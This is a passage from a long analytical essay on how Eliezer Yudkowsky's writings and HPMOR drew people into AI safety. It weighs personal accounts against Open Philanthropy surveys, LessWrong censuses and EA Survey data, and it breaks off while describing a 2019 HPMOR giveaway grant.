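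Some recent entrants do not mention him either. Aidan, a student, ran a leaked copy of Meta's Llama model at home in 2023 and found that it readily gave dangerous instructions. Aidan then trained a model to detect bone fractures for a school project, but it reached only about 55 per cent accuracy and Aidan could not work out why. Aidan wondered how anyone could understand the systems that make real decisions if such a small model was baffling. After looking for answers, Aidan found the 80,000 Hours website and began planning a career in AI safety, but admitted that the plan might well change.

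Another newcomer got a sense of the field from Scott Alexander, Nanda, and posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, then took an online course. After talking to someone already involved, the newcomer decided to start immediately. Yudkowsky may have influenced this person indirectly, since Alexander and Nanda had both read him years before.

Researchers can also dislike Yudkowsky's circle and still work on AI safety. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Many of them criticised MIRI, and common complaints about the field were that it relied too much on theory, kept too much to itself and put people off with strange or extreme views. These criticisms were about an organisation and a style of argument, not the Sequences or HPMOR in particular, and nobody from MIRI was available to respond. All 17 already took the danger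 from AI fairly seriously, so the interviews did not include people whom the style had driven away altogether.

### The adviser and the fanfic

In a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander wrote that he still meets bright young MIT students who work on AI safety. When he asks them why in public, they say something about their adviser, but later, in private, they admit "it was the fanfic". If he is right that some people are embarrassed to name a Harry Potter story as the reason for their career, public accounts will understate its influence.

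This is only Alexander's impression, and he does not say how many students he means or over how many years he met them. Students who talk to him probably read his blog, which makes them more likely than most to have read HPMOR. He is also praising the story exuberantly, claiming that it won over a substantial share of the world's cleverest science undergraduates. In the account's favour, Alexander had once suggested to Yudkowsky, as others had, that writing fan fiction might not be the best use of his time, and he offers the students as proof of how wrong he was.

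Both answers can be true. A student may have a particular project and the money to do it because of an adviser, but have looked for such an adviser because of HPMOR. In that case, the public answer is true but leaves out HPMOR.

Surveys would undercount HPMOR's influence if many researchers preferred not to admit it. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers entered the field because of HPMOR, and half of them would rather not say so. A survey that asked all 100 for signed answers would count only ten, and the other ten would be wrongly attributed to advisers, courses or more respectable books. An anonymous survey should reduce the error, though some people may still give their usual answer.

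The error would differ between texts. A doctoral student loses nothing by naming a book by an Oxford philosopher, so people have less reason to hide *Superintelligence* than HPMOR, and the Sequences are perhaps somewhere in between. A survey could therefore produce the wrong ranking of the three as well as the wrong numbers. Rationalists, however, might give HPMOR too much credit, especially when answering a survey on LessWrong, because a fondness for it is something members of the community share.

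Not everyone is embarrassed by HPMOR. Nanda and Turner both praised it publicly under their own names. But Nanda had already worked at Anthropic by then and Turner was finishing his doctorate, so they had less to lose than a first-year student who wants a professor's good opinion.

### Memory, loyalty and silence

Soares told his story twice, and the details differ. In *On saving the world*, he says he found LessWrong while doing research for his own website, and he leaves HPMOR and his 2008 reading out of the explanation. In the earlier post, written within months of the events, he gives HPMOR a small part and says he is not exactly sure how everything fell into place. He could honestly have told a survey that his first exposure was Overcoming Bias, HPMOR or a web search. In both versions, he already wanted to save the world, and the Sequences changed his mind about how to do it.

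Some of the dates are also doubtful. The interviewer who spoke to the eleven researchers says Turner read HPMOR at college, but a talk Turner gave at the college implies that he found it later. The same interviewer says Kumar read LessWrong in 2008, a year before it opened, so he was probably reading the essays on Overcoming Bias. Mistakes of this size hardly affect either man's story, but they make it harder to establish which text a person read first.

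People also tend to tell these stories in a way that favours books. In effective altruism (EA) they are known as origin stories, and one newsletter writer asked for them on Twitter and published the favourites. A career that began with a Harry Potter story is more fun to retell than one that began with a second-year university module. *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a data scientist's account from 2022, is a rare example of a less tidy story. The writer joined a local EA group, heard there about the danger from AI, found it weird and made up excuses for not thinking about it. The writer explains that the piece is very long because trial and error takes more words to describe than reading one thing and being convinced by it.

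Many of the people who praise the writings have ties to their author and would like the writings to have mattered, though they may still remember correctly. Soares is now president of Yudkowsky's institute, although he wrote both of his accounts before he worked there full-time. Nanda considers himself part of the rationalist community. In a passage preserved on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, Alexander wrote that half of what he knows comes from the Sequences and the other half from a basic medical education.

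People who came away unhappy have had reasons to keep quiet. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, says in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she had written little in public about her time there, largely because she was afraid. She found it easier after LessWrong's readers responded well to Zoe Curzi's account of a different organisation, Leverage. Taylor was writing about her time inside these organisations, not what first drew her to them, but the same fear could easily keep someone from writing about either. People who read the Sequences, tried alignment research for a year and went back to ordinary programming have less to fear, but hardly anyone asks them what brought them in.

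## What a funder's 2020 survey found

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people about how they had come to their careers. The grant-maker, which had been a major funder of the SPARC summer camp, wanted to know which kinds of recruitment worked before it paid for more. The respondents were doing or considering what effective altruists call longtermist work, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future. Many had chosen to focus on the risks from advanced AI, and others on biosecurity, which includes preventing catastrophic epidemics, or on finding and supporting more people to do longtermist work.

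The questionnaire listed 34 possible influences, including Yudkowsky's writing. Readers can therefore compare his writing with organisations, other authors and local groups on the same scale, which a collection of personal stories does not allow.

### Who answered

The survey was by invitation only. Specialists in fields such as technical AI safety recommended people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. As a rough guide, Open Philanthropy told the specialists to think of people they would rather keep in the field than see $150,000 donated to their second-favourite organisation.

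The funder sent 242 invitations and offered $200 for each completed questionnaire. It had estimated that the questionnaire would take two hours, but it probably took closer to three. About 90 per cent of the invitees still replied, so the missing answers would be unlikely to change the results much.

The choice of invitees probably mattered more. They had to know the ideas of EA or the rationalists fairly well, or be close to someone who could approach them, because the funder did not want its questions to seem strange. A machine learning researcher who had come to AI safety through an ordinary doctorate, with no ties to either community, was unlikely to be invited. The survey can therefore show how Yudkowsky's writing compared with other influences within this group, but not what share of all AI safety researchers his writing reached.

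Invitees were also meant to be fairly recent arrivals, whose careers had come to look more promising since mid-2017. In practice, they had first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015 on average, and took two to four years to come to the specialists' notice. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first of seven posts on the results, Eli Rose guesses that most of the reported effects happened between 2015 and 2018. By 2015, the last of the original Sequences was about six years old and HPMOR was ending. A survey like this tends to miss readers such as Nate Soares, whom the Sequences turned towards AI in 2012. If the writings mattered most while the field was tiny, these results understate their part in its history.

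AI researchers were only one group among the respondents. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted people by the work they seemed likely to do, with separate categories for technical AI work, AI policy and other AI jobs such as forecasting. These categories were rough, since about 15 per cent of people had a clear interest in two or more fields and a large group was classed as undecided, partly because respondents were fairly young. The rankings of influences pool everyone's answers, so a biosecurity researcher's opinion of the Sequences counts towards the same total as an alignment researcher's.

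About 39 per cent of respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68 per cent had studied a science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject. Seven per cent had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8 per cent each at Oxford and Cambridge, which are more than twice its size. MIT's EA group probably doesn't explain its high share, because respondents gave most of their credit for groups at leading universities to those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. Scott Alexander's story of MIT students won over by HPMOR would fit these figures, but so would the number of technically minded students at MIT or the funder's circle of acquaintances.

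### Four measures of influence

Respondents first wrote down, without seeing a list, anything since their teens that had made them likely to do more good than siblings or classmates with similar abilities and backgrounds. They then chose the four that had mattered most. Next, they saw the 34 named influences, rated each one and chose the best three. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four measures.

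| Measure | What respondents did | List shown? | What the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Chose the four things of any kind that had helped most | No | Share of all choices |
| Free-text mentions | Wrote about anything that had helped | No | Share of respondents who mentioned the item |
| Impact points | Rated how much each listed item had helped or hindered | Yes | Share of all points |
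| Top influences | Chose the three listed items that had helped most | Yes | Share of all choices |

The points worked as follows. An item earned 1 point from a respondent whom it had slightly helped, 3 from one whom it had helped and 10 from one whom it had helped a lot. Hindrance to the same three degrees cost it 1, 3 or 10 points. Nobody could use either of the two strongest ratings more than three times. People could tick more than one answer for an item, in which case the funder took the average. Someone who said that a website had slightly hindered them and had also helped them therefore gave it

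(−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point.

An item's final score was its share of the points that all the items received:

share = (total points for the item) / (total points for all items)

In a second version of each measure, the funder weighted each person's answers by its guess at how much good that person's career would do.

The choice of 1, 3 and 10 points affects the ranking. Suppose a book helped 30 people slightly and two others a lot, while a workshop helped five people a lot and no one else. Both get 50 points. If "helped a lot" were worth 5 points instead of 10, the book would get 40 and the workshop 25. A flatter scale favors texts with many readers, and nobody knows which scale is right.

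Counting top factors avoids this difficulty but leaves very small numbers. Of the 867 choices respondents made, about 62 per cent were for things such as a supportive family, an open mind or medical school, rather than a particular person, organisation, written work or place for discussion. CFAR came fourth on the unweighted version of this measure, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it, so a few different answers could have moved it several places.

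### Where the writings ranked

Yudkowsky's works were in the top tier, among the influences that did well on several measures. Rose lists six others there:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which earned most of its points through its conferences
- local and university EA groups
- Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute
- the works of Nick Bostrom
- the works of the philosopher Peter Singer

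LessWrong and CFAR were in a second tier with OpenAI. All three scored as well as the leaders on some measures and clearly worse on others.

Open Philanthropy did not rank the items within each tier. It published only the ten highest scores on each measure, because it feared that people would think worse of low-scoring organisations than the evidence justified. Still, no item received more than 10 per cent of the impact points, and an even split among the 34 items would have given each just under 3 per cent. Yudkowsky's writing was therefore one of several large influences on this group, and most of the credit went to other items. The highest-scoring items had about 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring. Open Philanthropy had thought beforehand that a few efforts might be more than 100 times as effective as the others.

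The funder split the rationalist route across several items on its list, which lowered the route's overall score. Respondents had to judge LessWrong separately from the Sequences and the rest of Yudkowsky's writing, although the Sequences are on LessWrong and many people read them there. A reader who came to the site for the essays and stayed for the discussion had to divide the credit between the two items. When people named a programme that MIRI and CFAR ran together, the funder gave half the credit to each organisation. The ranking also doesn't separate the Sequences from HPMOR, so it can't be used to tell which had more influence.

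Depending on the measure, written works of all kinds received 20 to 30 per cent of the impact that respondents reported for the listed items, organisations 60 to 70 per cent, and groups, forums and other places for discussion 10 to 20 per cent. On the top-factors measure, the funder could also count personal contacts, such as a friend or colleague who gave advice. Organisations then received roughly 40 per cent, individuals 30, written works 15 and places for discussion 10.

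That 15 per cent is a share of the choices in those four categories, which made up only about 38 per cent of the 867. Written works therefore had around 6 per cent of the total, or some 50 choices, spread over Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Singer and every other author on the list. Respondents could name anything in their lives, and few put a text among the four things that had mattered most.

That is less damaging to the writings than it sounds. People are likely to remember the organisation that hired or trained them, because it came last and paid them, and earlier readers of the writings had founded or staffed some of those organisations. The funder also did not adjust for cost. One author's essays and a free Harry Potter story matched or beat organisations with offices, staff and annual budgets, and reaching another reader with either text costs almost nothing.

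### First encounters

The survey also asked how people had first learned about EA or related ideas, including rationality and the risk of human extinction. Open Philanthropy read each answer and labelled it with up to three sources, though about 85 per cent of people had only one. The most common source was a personal contact, such as a friend or relative. LessWrong and HPMOR, which had separate labels, together accounted for a somewhat larger share of first encounters than in the EA Survey, a much bigger and less selective poll of the movement in the same year.

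If a friend mentioned HPMOR in passing and the respondent loved it, read it all and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, the funder credited HPMOR rather than the friend. It reasoned that almost anybody could have recommended the story, but no other book could have taken its place. The funder was not sure that it had applied this rule consistently or that the rule was wise. The rule affects the count, because 36 per cent of first encounters involved another person in some way, about ten percentage points more than the funder attributed to personal contact.

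Bostrom's work was in the top tier for impact, but it introduced fewer people to these ideas than classes at school or university did, and classes accounted for only 4 per cent. Most of the people who valued *Superintelligence* or his papers had evidently met the ideas elsewhere and read him afterwards. Alex Turner also came to Bostrom later, after HPMOR. Yudkowsky's writing seems to have mattered both at first encounter and later, since it introduced some people to the ideas and was also among the things that respondents thought had helped them most.

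Some people who missed one introduction to these ideas would have had another. Thirteen respondents said they came across two sets of ideas separately, often rationality and effective altruism, and only later learned that they were connected. The survey had not asked about this, so the true number was probably higher.

The median age at first encounter was 20. About 27 per cent of those who gave an age had been 18 or younger, so Neel Nanda and Sonia Joseph, who were reading HPMOR at 14, were unusually early. On average, respondents said the best age would have been about 16, and many wished they had known of these ideas before choosing what to study. Open Philanthropy took this as encouragement for work with high-school pupils. It also acknowledged that people may like to imagine they would always have been receptive, and may remember their younger selves as more like their present selves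 than they were.

### Negative reactions

Open Philanthropy asked people how much each item had helped and how they felt about it. It scored feelings about each item as the share of non-neutral answers that were positive. For example, an item that 40 people liked, 10 disliked and 60 felt neutral about would score 80 per cent. Open Philanthropy classed 10 of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it.

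On average, those ten scored lower than the rest. Respondents more often disliked them and more often said they had been a hindrance. However, some rationalist organisations and texts scored highly, and one of the low scores came from so few answers that it could be due to chance. The most disliked item, with only 17 per cent of its reactions positive, was unrelated to the rationalists. The funder named none of these items, so it is unknown whether Yudkowsky's writing was among the controversial ones.

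An item could annoy many people and still score very well on impact, because the feelings score counted people while the impact points gave more weight to larger effects. One person whom a text had helped a lot offset ten whom it had slightly hindered. Reports of hindrance were uncommon, making up less than 10 per cent of the points for all but a few items.

Negative responses would be uncommon in a survey of this kind however many readers were put off, because everyone who answered had ended up in or near the work that the funder valued. If an essay won over five readers and put off fifty, the five might be among the respondents and say how much it helped, but the fifty would have gone into other careers and not been invited. The essay would have the same score if it had put off no one. Only people whom a text had partly repelled, and who came in anyway, could lower its score. Such people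 complained more about the rationalist items, which is some reason to suspect that others left altogether, but it doesn't show how many.

### What the list and the weights did

People gave different answers once they had seen the list. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second on the two measures that used the list, but 13th or 15th on the two that did not. Local EA groups ranked fourth or seventh with the list, but first or level with 80,000 Hours without it. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named a listed item among their top factors, but when later choosing their top influences, preferred a different listed item that they had not named before.

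People asked whether a named organisation helped them may instead answer whether they like it. Others may be reminded of real help they had forgotten. The funder could not tell which happened more often and recommended weighting the four measures about equally. Its own high score had a simpler explanation. The funder knew who had written each answer, many respondents depended on its grants or might later want one, and some may have been thanking it for money that had passed through other organisations on the list.

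This objection applies less to Yudkowsky's writing than to most of the items, because his writing stayed in the top tier both on measures that used the list and on those that didn't. Anyone embarrassed that HPMOR had influenced them also had little reason to hide it from a grant-maker that already knew the story and its readers. But leaders of MIRI, CFAR and other organisations on the list had commented on the questionnaire, and some of the specialists who recommended respondents worked for listed organisations. Even the questions without a list came from a funder whose interests respondents knew, so they may have thought first of influences from inside the community.

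The list seems to have been fair, since in their open answers respondents named no important influence that the funder had overlooked. The closest was the blog Wait But Why, which was important to only a few people. Its article on AI had also first led Ondrej Bajgar toward the field.

The results also depend on how Open Philanthropy weighted respondents, a process it called guesswork. A person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights of 50. Most respondents got less than 100, and a few got far more. Advisers assigned the weights from short summaries of people's histories and plans. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive. Open Philanthropy kept the individual weights private.

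OpenAI did much better with weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had helped them. Written works, by contrast, received a slightly smaller share of the credit when the top-factors measure was weighted, which means that the people the funder rated most highly were a little less inclined to name a text. The funder's main results hardly changed when it left out the roughly 30 per cent of respondents with the lowest weights.

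The unweighted figures are better for estimating how many people the writings helped to recruit, while the weighted figures are better for estimating how much good those recruits are likely to do, if one trusts the funder's opinion of whose work is valuable.

### The 2023 survey

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. One of its grantmakers published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay urging people to set up programmes that bring others into the field. Respondents again named the four most important influences on their careers without a list to choose from. This time the funder published a count for each common answer, and "Eliezer's writing" was the fourth most common.

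| Influence | Respondents naming it, out of 329 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

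Far more respondents named Yudkowsky than any other author. More named him than named MacAskill and Singer combined, two philosophers whose books helped found effective altruism, and three times as many named him as named Bostrom. The survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, five years or more after HPMOR ended, so people were still finding the old texts or still crediting them with an influence. Seven respondents also named ESPR, SPARC's European sister camp.

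The 11 per cent figure does not mean that Yudkowsky's influence had grown since 2020, because it is the share of respondents who chose him, whereas the earlier survey's figures were shares of all choices. If each of the 329 respondents had named four influences, his 37 choices would have been under 3 per cent of the 1,316 total.

The survey also had some common weaknesses. The funder found some of its respondents through recruitment organisations, and respondents knew the funder was running the survey. It sorted their answers into categories by hand and acknowledged that some of the categories were subjective. A member of the team that funds many of the programmes in the results wrote the essay, and wanted to show that such programmes change careers.

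The author also asked several people with successful careers in AI safety what had influenced them, and chose which replies to print. Nanda described how he got from HPMOR to his year of internships. The story led him to LessWrong and effective altruism, and at 17 or 18 he met people in the community at ESPR. At university he still found AI safety "kind of weird and vague", until a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out more about the work instead of waiting to feel certain.

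Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, read HPMOR and LessWrong in high school. He did not expect very capable AI to arrive soon until about 2020, when he came across the idea again through effective altruism while doing a doctorate in physics. A person with his history could reasonably leave HPMOR out if asked to name only four influences.

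## Other surveys and the trend since 2020

Open Philanthropy surveyed a few hundred people whom specialists had selected, but two other series of surveys cover wider groups. LessWrong's users have held a census of the site in most years since 2009, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveys the effective altruism movement every year or two. Respondents to both report how they found the site or the movement, which gives a rough idea of what share came through Yudkowsky's writings and whether that share is shrinking.

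### LessWrong's readers

HPMOR has nearly always brought more people to LessWrong than any other source. In 2013 about a quarter of census respondents had come through it. *2022 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2023) reports 51 out of 177, or 28.8 per cent. The share was 28.5 per cent in 2023 and fell to 21.9 per cent in 2024, when the next largest source was Scott Alexander's blog, with 17.3 per cent.

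The fall in 2024 may not mean much. If both years' respondents had been random samples of the site's users, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. But they were not random samples, and the number of respondents halved from 558 to 279 in 2024, when Screwtape had less time to advertise the census. However, half of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier census, compared with under a third the year before. Long-standing users are more likely to have come through HPMOR, so this change should have raised HPMOR's share.

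Newer users give a better idea of the trend. In 2023, Screwtape looked separately at the 302 respondents who had been in the community for five years or less. Of these, 21.5 per cent had come through HPMOR, compared with 38 per cent of the other 221. In 2024, Screwtape looked at the 42 people who had arrived within the past year. Eight named HPMOR and nine named Alexander's blog. With a sample this small, the true share for HPMOR could easily be anywhere from 10 to 33 per cent. Still, HPMOR was bringing people to a discussion site almost ten years after its last chapter came out, which few web serials do.

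Other rationalist fiction has never brought in people on a similar scale. When the census offered it as a separate answer, about 1 per cent of people chose it. Screwtape, who also came through HPMOR, wondered whether the story had brought people in because it told them where to go next, but found that only one or two of the author's notes on FanFiction.Net mentioned LessWrong, though Yudkowsky had published the story there under the pen name Less Wrong. Screwtape guessed that HPMOR had reached an audience that economics blogs could not, and that most of the people a Harry Potter story could bring in had already come.

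HPMOR's share leaves out some of Yudkowsky's other readers. Another 10 per cent of respondents in 2022, and 8 per cent in 2024, said they had been around since the Overcoming Bias days, when he was writing the Sequences on that blog, though some of them may have gone there for Robin Hanson. The answers are a little unreliable, since four people in 2023 claimed both to have been there from the start and to have joined within the past five years.

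The share of respondents who work in AI or study it was 18.0 per cent in 2022, 15.6 per cent in 2023 and 15.4 per cent in 2024. This category doesn't separate people who try to make AI safe from people who make it more capable. Screwtape also didn't publish how many of this group had come through HPMOR. At the same rate as other respondents, it would be about 23 of the 82 who answered in 2023, but there is no particular reason to think the rates were the same.

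Working in AI can also lead people to rationalist writing. So much alignment research appeared on LessWrong in the early 2020s that the 2023 census included a question about whether this had been good for the world, and the average answer was 6.7 out of 10. Machine learning engineers now have a professional reason to read the site, and some of those 82 people probably worked in AI before they had heard of Yudkowsky.

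The community has been getting older too. The average respondent was 27 in the censuses from 2009 to 2014, 28 in 2016, 30 in 2022 and 32 in 2024. Part of this increase may come from changes in who answers. But Open Philanthropy's respondents had typically first encountered these ideas at about 20, so a site with fewer young readers is probably a weaker source of future researchers than it was in 2012.

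There is no newer result. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) was open until early January 2026, and Screwtape planned to analyse the answers later that month. In mid-2026, LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of community polls, listed the invitation to take the survey but no results.

### Effective altruists

LessWrong has declined much more as an entry point to the wider EA movement. The EA Survey asks where people first heard of effective altruism and lets them choose one answer. In 2014, 39.1 per cent chose LessWrong, making it the most common source. By 2019, its share had fallen to 9.6 per cent. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, LessWrong was one of several sources whose shares fell by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points over the next year, which leaves about 8 per cent.

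Two years later, Willem Sleegers and David Moss's *EA Survey 2022* still listed it among the sources in decline. In the 2024 survey, 7.7 per cent of men and 3.6 per cent of women had first heard of EA there. Most respondents were men, so the overall figure was probably between 6 and 7 per cent.

The 2014 figure was almost certainly too high. The organisers had advertised that survey on LessWrong and in Facebook groups, and people who discussed the results at the time warned that it had probably oversampled heavy users of both. Much of the apparent drop between 2014 and 2019 could therefore be a change in who answered. But Moss found that even within the 2018 survey, people who had heard of EA earlier were more likely to credit LessWrong. About half of those who joined in 2017 or 2018 credited 80,000 Hours.

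A second survey question covers what was important in getting people involved, and respondents can choose as many answers as they like. LessWrong's share on this question fell from 44.1 per cent in 2014 to about 20 per cent in 2017 and has stayed near that level. So roughly three times as many people in 2024 said that LessWrong had helped to draw them in as said they had first heard of EA there. LessWrong seems to be about as important as it was in 2017 for people who, for example, hear about EA from a friend, join a student group and only then start reading the Sequences.

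In the 2022 survey, HPMOR was the most commonly named book after those of Peter Singer and William MacAskill. In 2024, 111 people said that a book had introduced them to EA, and about five named HPMOR. That is an undercount, because others chose LessWrong as their source and then mentioned the story when asked for details. The survey's categories split Yudkowsky's readers between "LessWrong" and "book, article, or blog post", much as Open Philanthropy's list split them between his writing and the site.

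In about 2018 the survey's team looked separately at respondents who supported work on AI and the long-term future. LessWrong had introduced 26 per cent of them to EA, compared with 12 per cent of the whole sample, and no other source showed a similar difference. Only some of these respondents would have worked on the cause themselves, but a figure for the whole movement will still understate LessWrong's part in bringing people to AI safety, possibly by half.

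### What the figures measure

The table sets out the main results. The numbers in the third column are people who answered the question, except where marked.

| Year | Population | Number | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | LessWrong readers | 1,636 in the whole census | How did you find out about LessWrong? | HPMOR, about 25% |
| 2022 | LessWrong readers | 177 | The same | HPMOR, 28.8% |
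| 2023 | LessWrong readers | 523 | The same | HPMOR, 28.5% |
| 2024 | LessWrong readers | 260 | The same | HPMOR, 21.9% |
| 2024 | LessWrong readers who joined in the past year | 42 | The same | HPMOR, 19.0% |
| 2022 | LessWrong readers | 178 | In what field do you work or study? | AI, 18.0% |
| 2023 | LessWrong readers | 526 | The same | AI, 15.6% |
| 2024 | LessWrong readers | 267 | The same | AI, 15.4% |
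| 2019 | Effective altruists | 2,137 | Where did you first hear about EA? | LessWrong, 9.6% |
| 2020 | Effective altruists | 1,912 | The same | LessWrong, about 8% |
| 2022 | Effective altruists | Over 3,500 in the whole survey | The same | LessWrong, in decline |
| 2024 | Effective altruists | About 2,100 in the whole survey | The same | LessWrong, probably 6–7% |

The census covers users of one website, most of whom do not do AI safety research for a living. In 2024 the largest group, 37 per cent, had ordinary computing jobs such as programming. It also leaves out alignment researchers who never visit LessWrong or who visit but don't take the census. The last column therefore doesn't show that HPMOR is three or four times as important as LessWrong, or that a fifth of AI safety researchers owe their careers to HPMOR.

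The people who do answer are also unusually devoted. In 2022, about 40 per cent of them had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. HPMOR was the most popular favourite book, with 15 of 113 votes, followed by the science fiction novel *Hyperion* with five. People who love HPMOR are presumably more willing to spend half an hour on a questionnaire about the community it led them to.

Neither survey included a question about where people first heard of the risks from AI. About 60 per cent of EA longtermists had previously prioritised another cause, so where they first heard of EA may have had little to do with AI.

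First exposure also doesn't establish cause. Someone who found LessWrong through HPMOR in 2011 and became an alignment researcher in 2021 had ten years of other influences in between.

Where a survey is advertised also affects its results. In 2020 a quarter of the EA Survey's respondents had reached it through a link from 80,000 Hours, and 12.8 per cent of all respondents had first heard of EA from that organisation. When Rethink Priorities left out everyone who had followed the link, the figure dropped to around 8 per cent. A similar test in 2024 cut the share who had first heard of EA from Scott Alexander's blog from 8.4 to 4.6 per cent. These tests overcorrect, because people who found EA through a source are more likely to see a survey advertised there. They still show that where a survey is advertised can change a result by a few percentage points, and LessWrong's results from 2019 to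 2024 differ by no more than that.

### A falling share and a steady number

Suppose that in one year 20 people enter a field because of Yudkowsky's writings and 80 enter by other routes. The writings' share is

20 / (20 + 80) = 20%.

Five years later, the writings still bring in 20 people, but university groups, courses and newspapers bring in 380:

20 / (20 + 380) = 5%.

The share of people who came to the field through these writings has fallen by three quarters, although the number has not changed. The number matters more for judging whether the old texts still influence new readers, and the share for judging how much the field depends on them.

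At least one source has lost share while bringing in a similar number of people. The *EA Survey 2022* lists GiveWell among the declining sources, but in the discussion below it a member of the survey's team pointed out that the number of people who had come through GiveWell was similar from year to year. Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, had lost numbers as well as share. Nobody in the discussion gave the count for LessWrong.

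Based on the published percentages, LessWrong had introduced roughly 205 of the respondents in 2019, 150 in 2020 and perhaps 135 in 2024. The drop from 2019 to 2020 is too large to be explained by growth elsewhere, because the number of people answering the question fell by only a tenth. After 2020 the count hardly changes, given how rough these estimates are. However, the totals include everyone still in the movement who answered, whenever they joined. LessWrong's readers may have stopped joining, or those who joined long ago may have left or stopped answering surveys.

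Readers who discussed the 2022 results proposed several reasons for the shift. One was that any site does best in its early years, when it reaches the people who are easiest to persuade, which is close to Screwtape's guess about HPMOR. Another was the difference in spending. Open Philanthropy had by then spent at least $211 million on expanding the part of the movement concerned with the long-term future, and 80,000 Hours had spent $2.6 million on marketing in 2022 alone, while nobody was spending comparable sums to advertise the Sequences. A third was that some LessWrong users had come to dislike the movement's main organisations and spent less time in places where they would see the survey, which would lower LessWrong's share even if it had introduced just as many people.

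The 80,000 Hours figures at least partly support the explanation based on money. In 2014 and 2015, between 3 and 5 per cent of respondents had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours. By 2024 the share was 15.8 per cent, and among the most recent arrivals it was 24.6 per cent. Since each person can choose only one source, growth on this scale would have lowered LessWrong's share even if LessWrong had brought in as many people as ever.

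The decline is less visible among people closer to AI safety work. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 11 per cent of respondents still put Yudkowsky's writing among the four main influences on their careers. That question was about influence, so it is more comparable to the EA Survey's question about getting involved, where LessWrong's share has been flat since 2017. Together, the surveys suggest that the writings introduce a smaller proportion of newcomers to these ideas than they did ten years ago, but have kept more of their importance for people who are already interested.

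### The newest entrants

All this evidence is weakest for people who have entered the field since 2023, who may soon outnumber everyone who came before them. Open Philanthropy's second survey mostly covers earlier arrivals, and the EA Survey covers a movement in which AI is one cause among several. The 2024 LessWrong census included only 42 people who had recently joined the site, and most of them probably don't work on AI.

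Many newcomers now pass through training programmes. These include MATS, where trainees do research under established mentors; BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses; ARENA, which teaches the programming skills that safety research requires; and AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on a project part-time. Answers on their application forms could settle much of the uncertainty, but none of the four seems to have published figures on where its applicants first came across the danger from AI.

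MATS has published other data about its applicants, including a comparison of research interests by gender among 719 people who applied to its programmes for summer 2024 and the following winter. Interpretability attracted the highest proportion of men, and AI governance the highest proportion of women. MATS could tabulate answers about first exposure just as easily, but an anonymous form after selection would be a better place to ask, because applicants want to impress the people who choose them.

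The best-known survey of alignment researchers themselves doesn't help either, because it didn't cover how they had come to alignment. In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 of them and about 250 effective altruists. It asked about their backgrounds and current roles, gave them personality and moral psychology tests, and asked for their views on the field, such as which research looked promising.

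Most of these researchers were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been involved in the field for two years or more. A typical respondent had therefore entered in 2022 or later, at least seven years after HPMOR ended. AE Studio had recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. One critic thought that busy senior researchers would have ignored the invitation, which would make the field look younger than it was. The company replied that about 80 per cent of the researchers had funding for their work and about three quarters had been doing it for more than a year. The respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

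Even if AE Studio had asked researchers how they entered the field, its survey would probably have exaggerated the share who came through Yudkowsky's writings, because researchers who answer an invitation on LessWrong already read the site. A fairer sample could start from laboratory staff lists and the bylines of alignment papers, and include people who have never visited LessWrong.

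## Giving HPMOR to olympiad winners

Volunteers have planned or run at least three HPMOR giveaways since 2019, all aimed mainly at gifted students. Surveys ask people who already read LessWrong or work near AI safety how they got there. In a giveaway, the organisers choose who receives the book and can in principle count how many recipients later enter the field, including those who never opened it. Giveaways are therefore the closest thing to a test of whether the book leads people into the field, although none of the organisers seems to have compared recipients with similar people who got no book.

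### The 2019 recommendation

In the same round as Alex Turner's grant, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin, who had applied on behalf of EA Russia. He wanted to give HPMOR to contestants at two competitions, and expected about 200 recipients at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and 450 at the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in St Petersburg. The 650 included every contestant, not only the winners mentioned in the grant's title. Each would receive the whole story, about 2,000 pages in four hardback volumes, possibly with a leaflet from CFAR about effective altruism and rationality.

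The Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve the fund's grants. Before it reached a decision on this one, a private donor offered to pay instead.

Oliver Habryka made the case for the grant by answering three questions, starting with how reading HPMOR affects people. He wrote that "a substantial number of top people in our community" had joined because of the story and credited it with much of their approach to the long-term future. They included some of that round's grant recipients and some of the people choosing them. He also thought the story taught scientific thinking unusually well, partly because readers can predict the ending from the clues, as many did. The characters also care about humanity's future and act on that concern.

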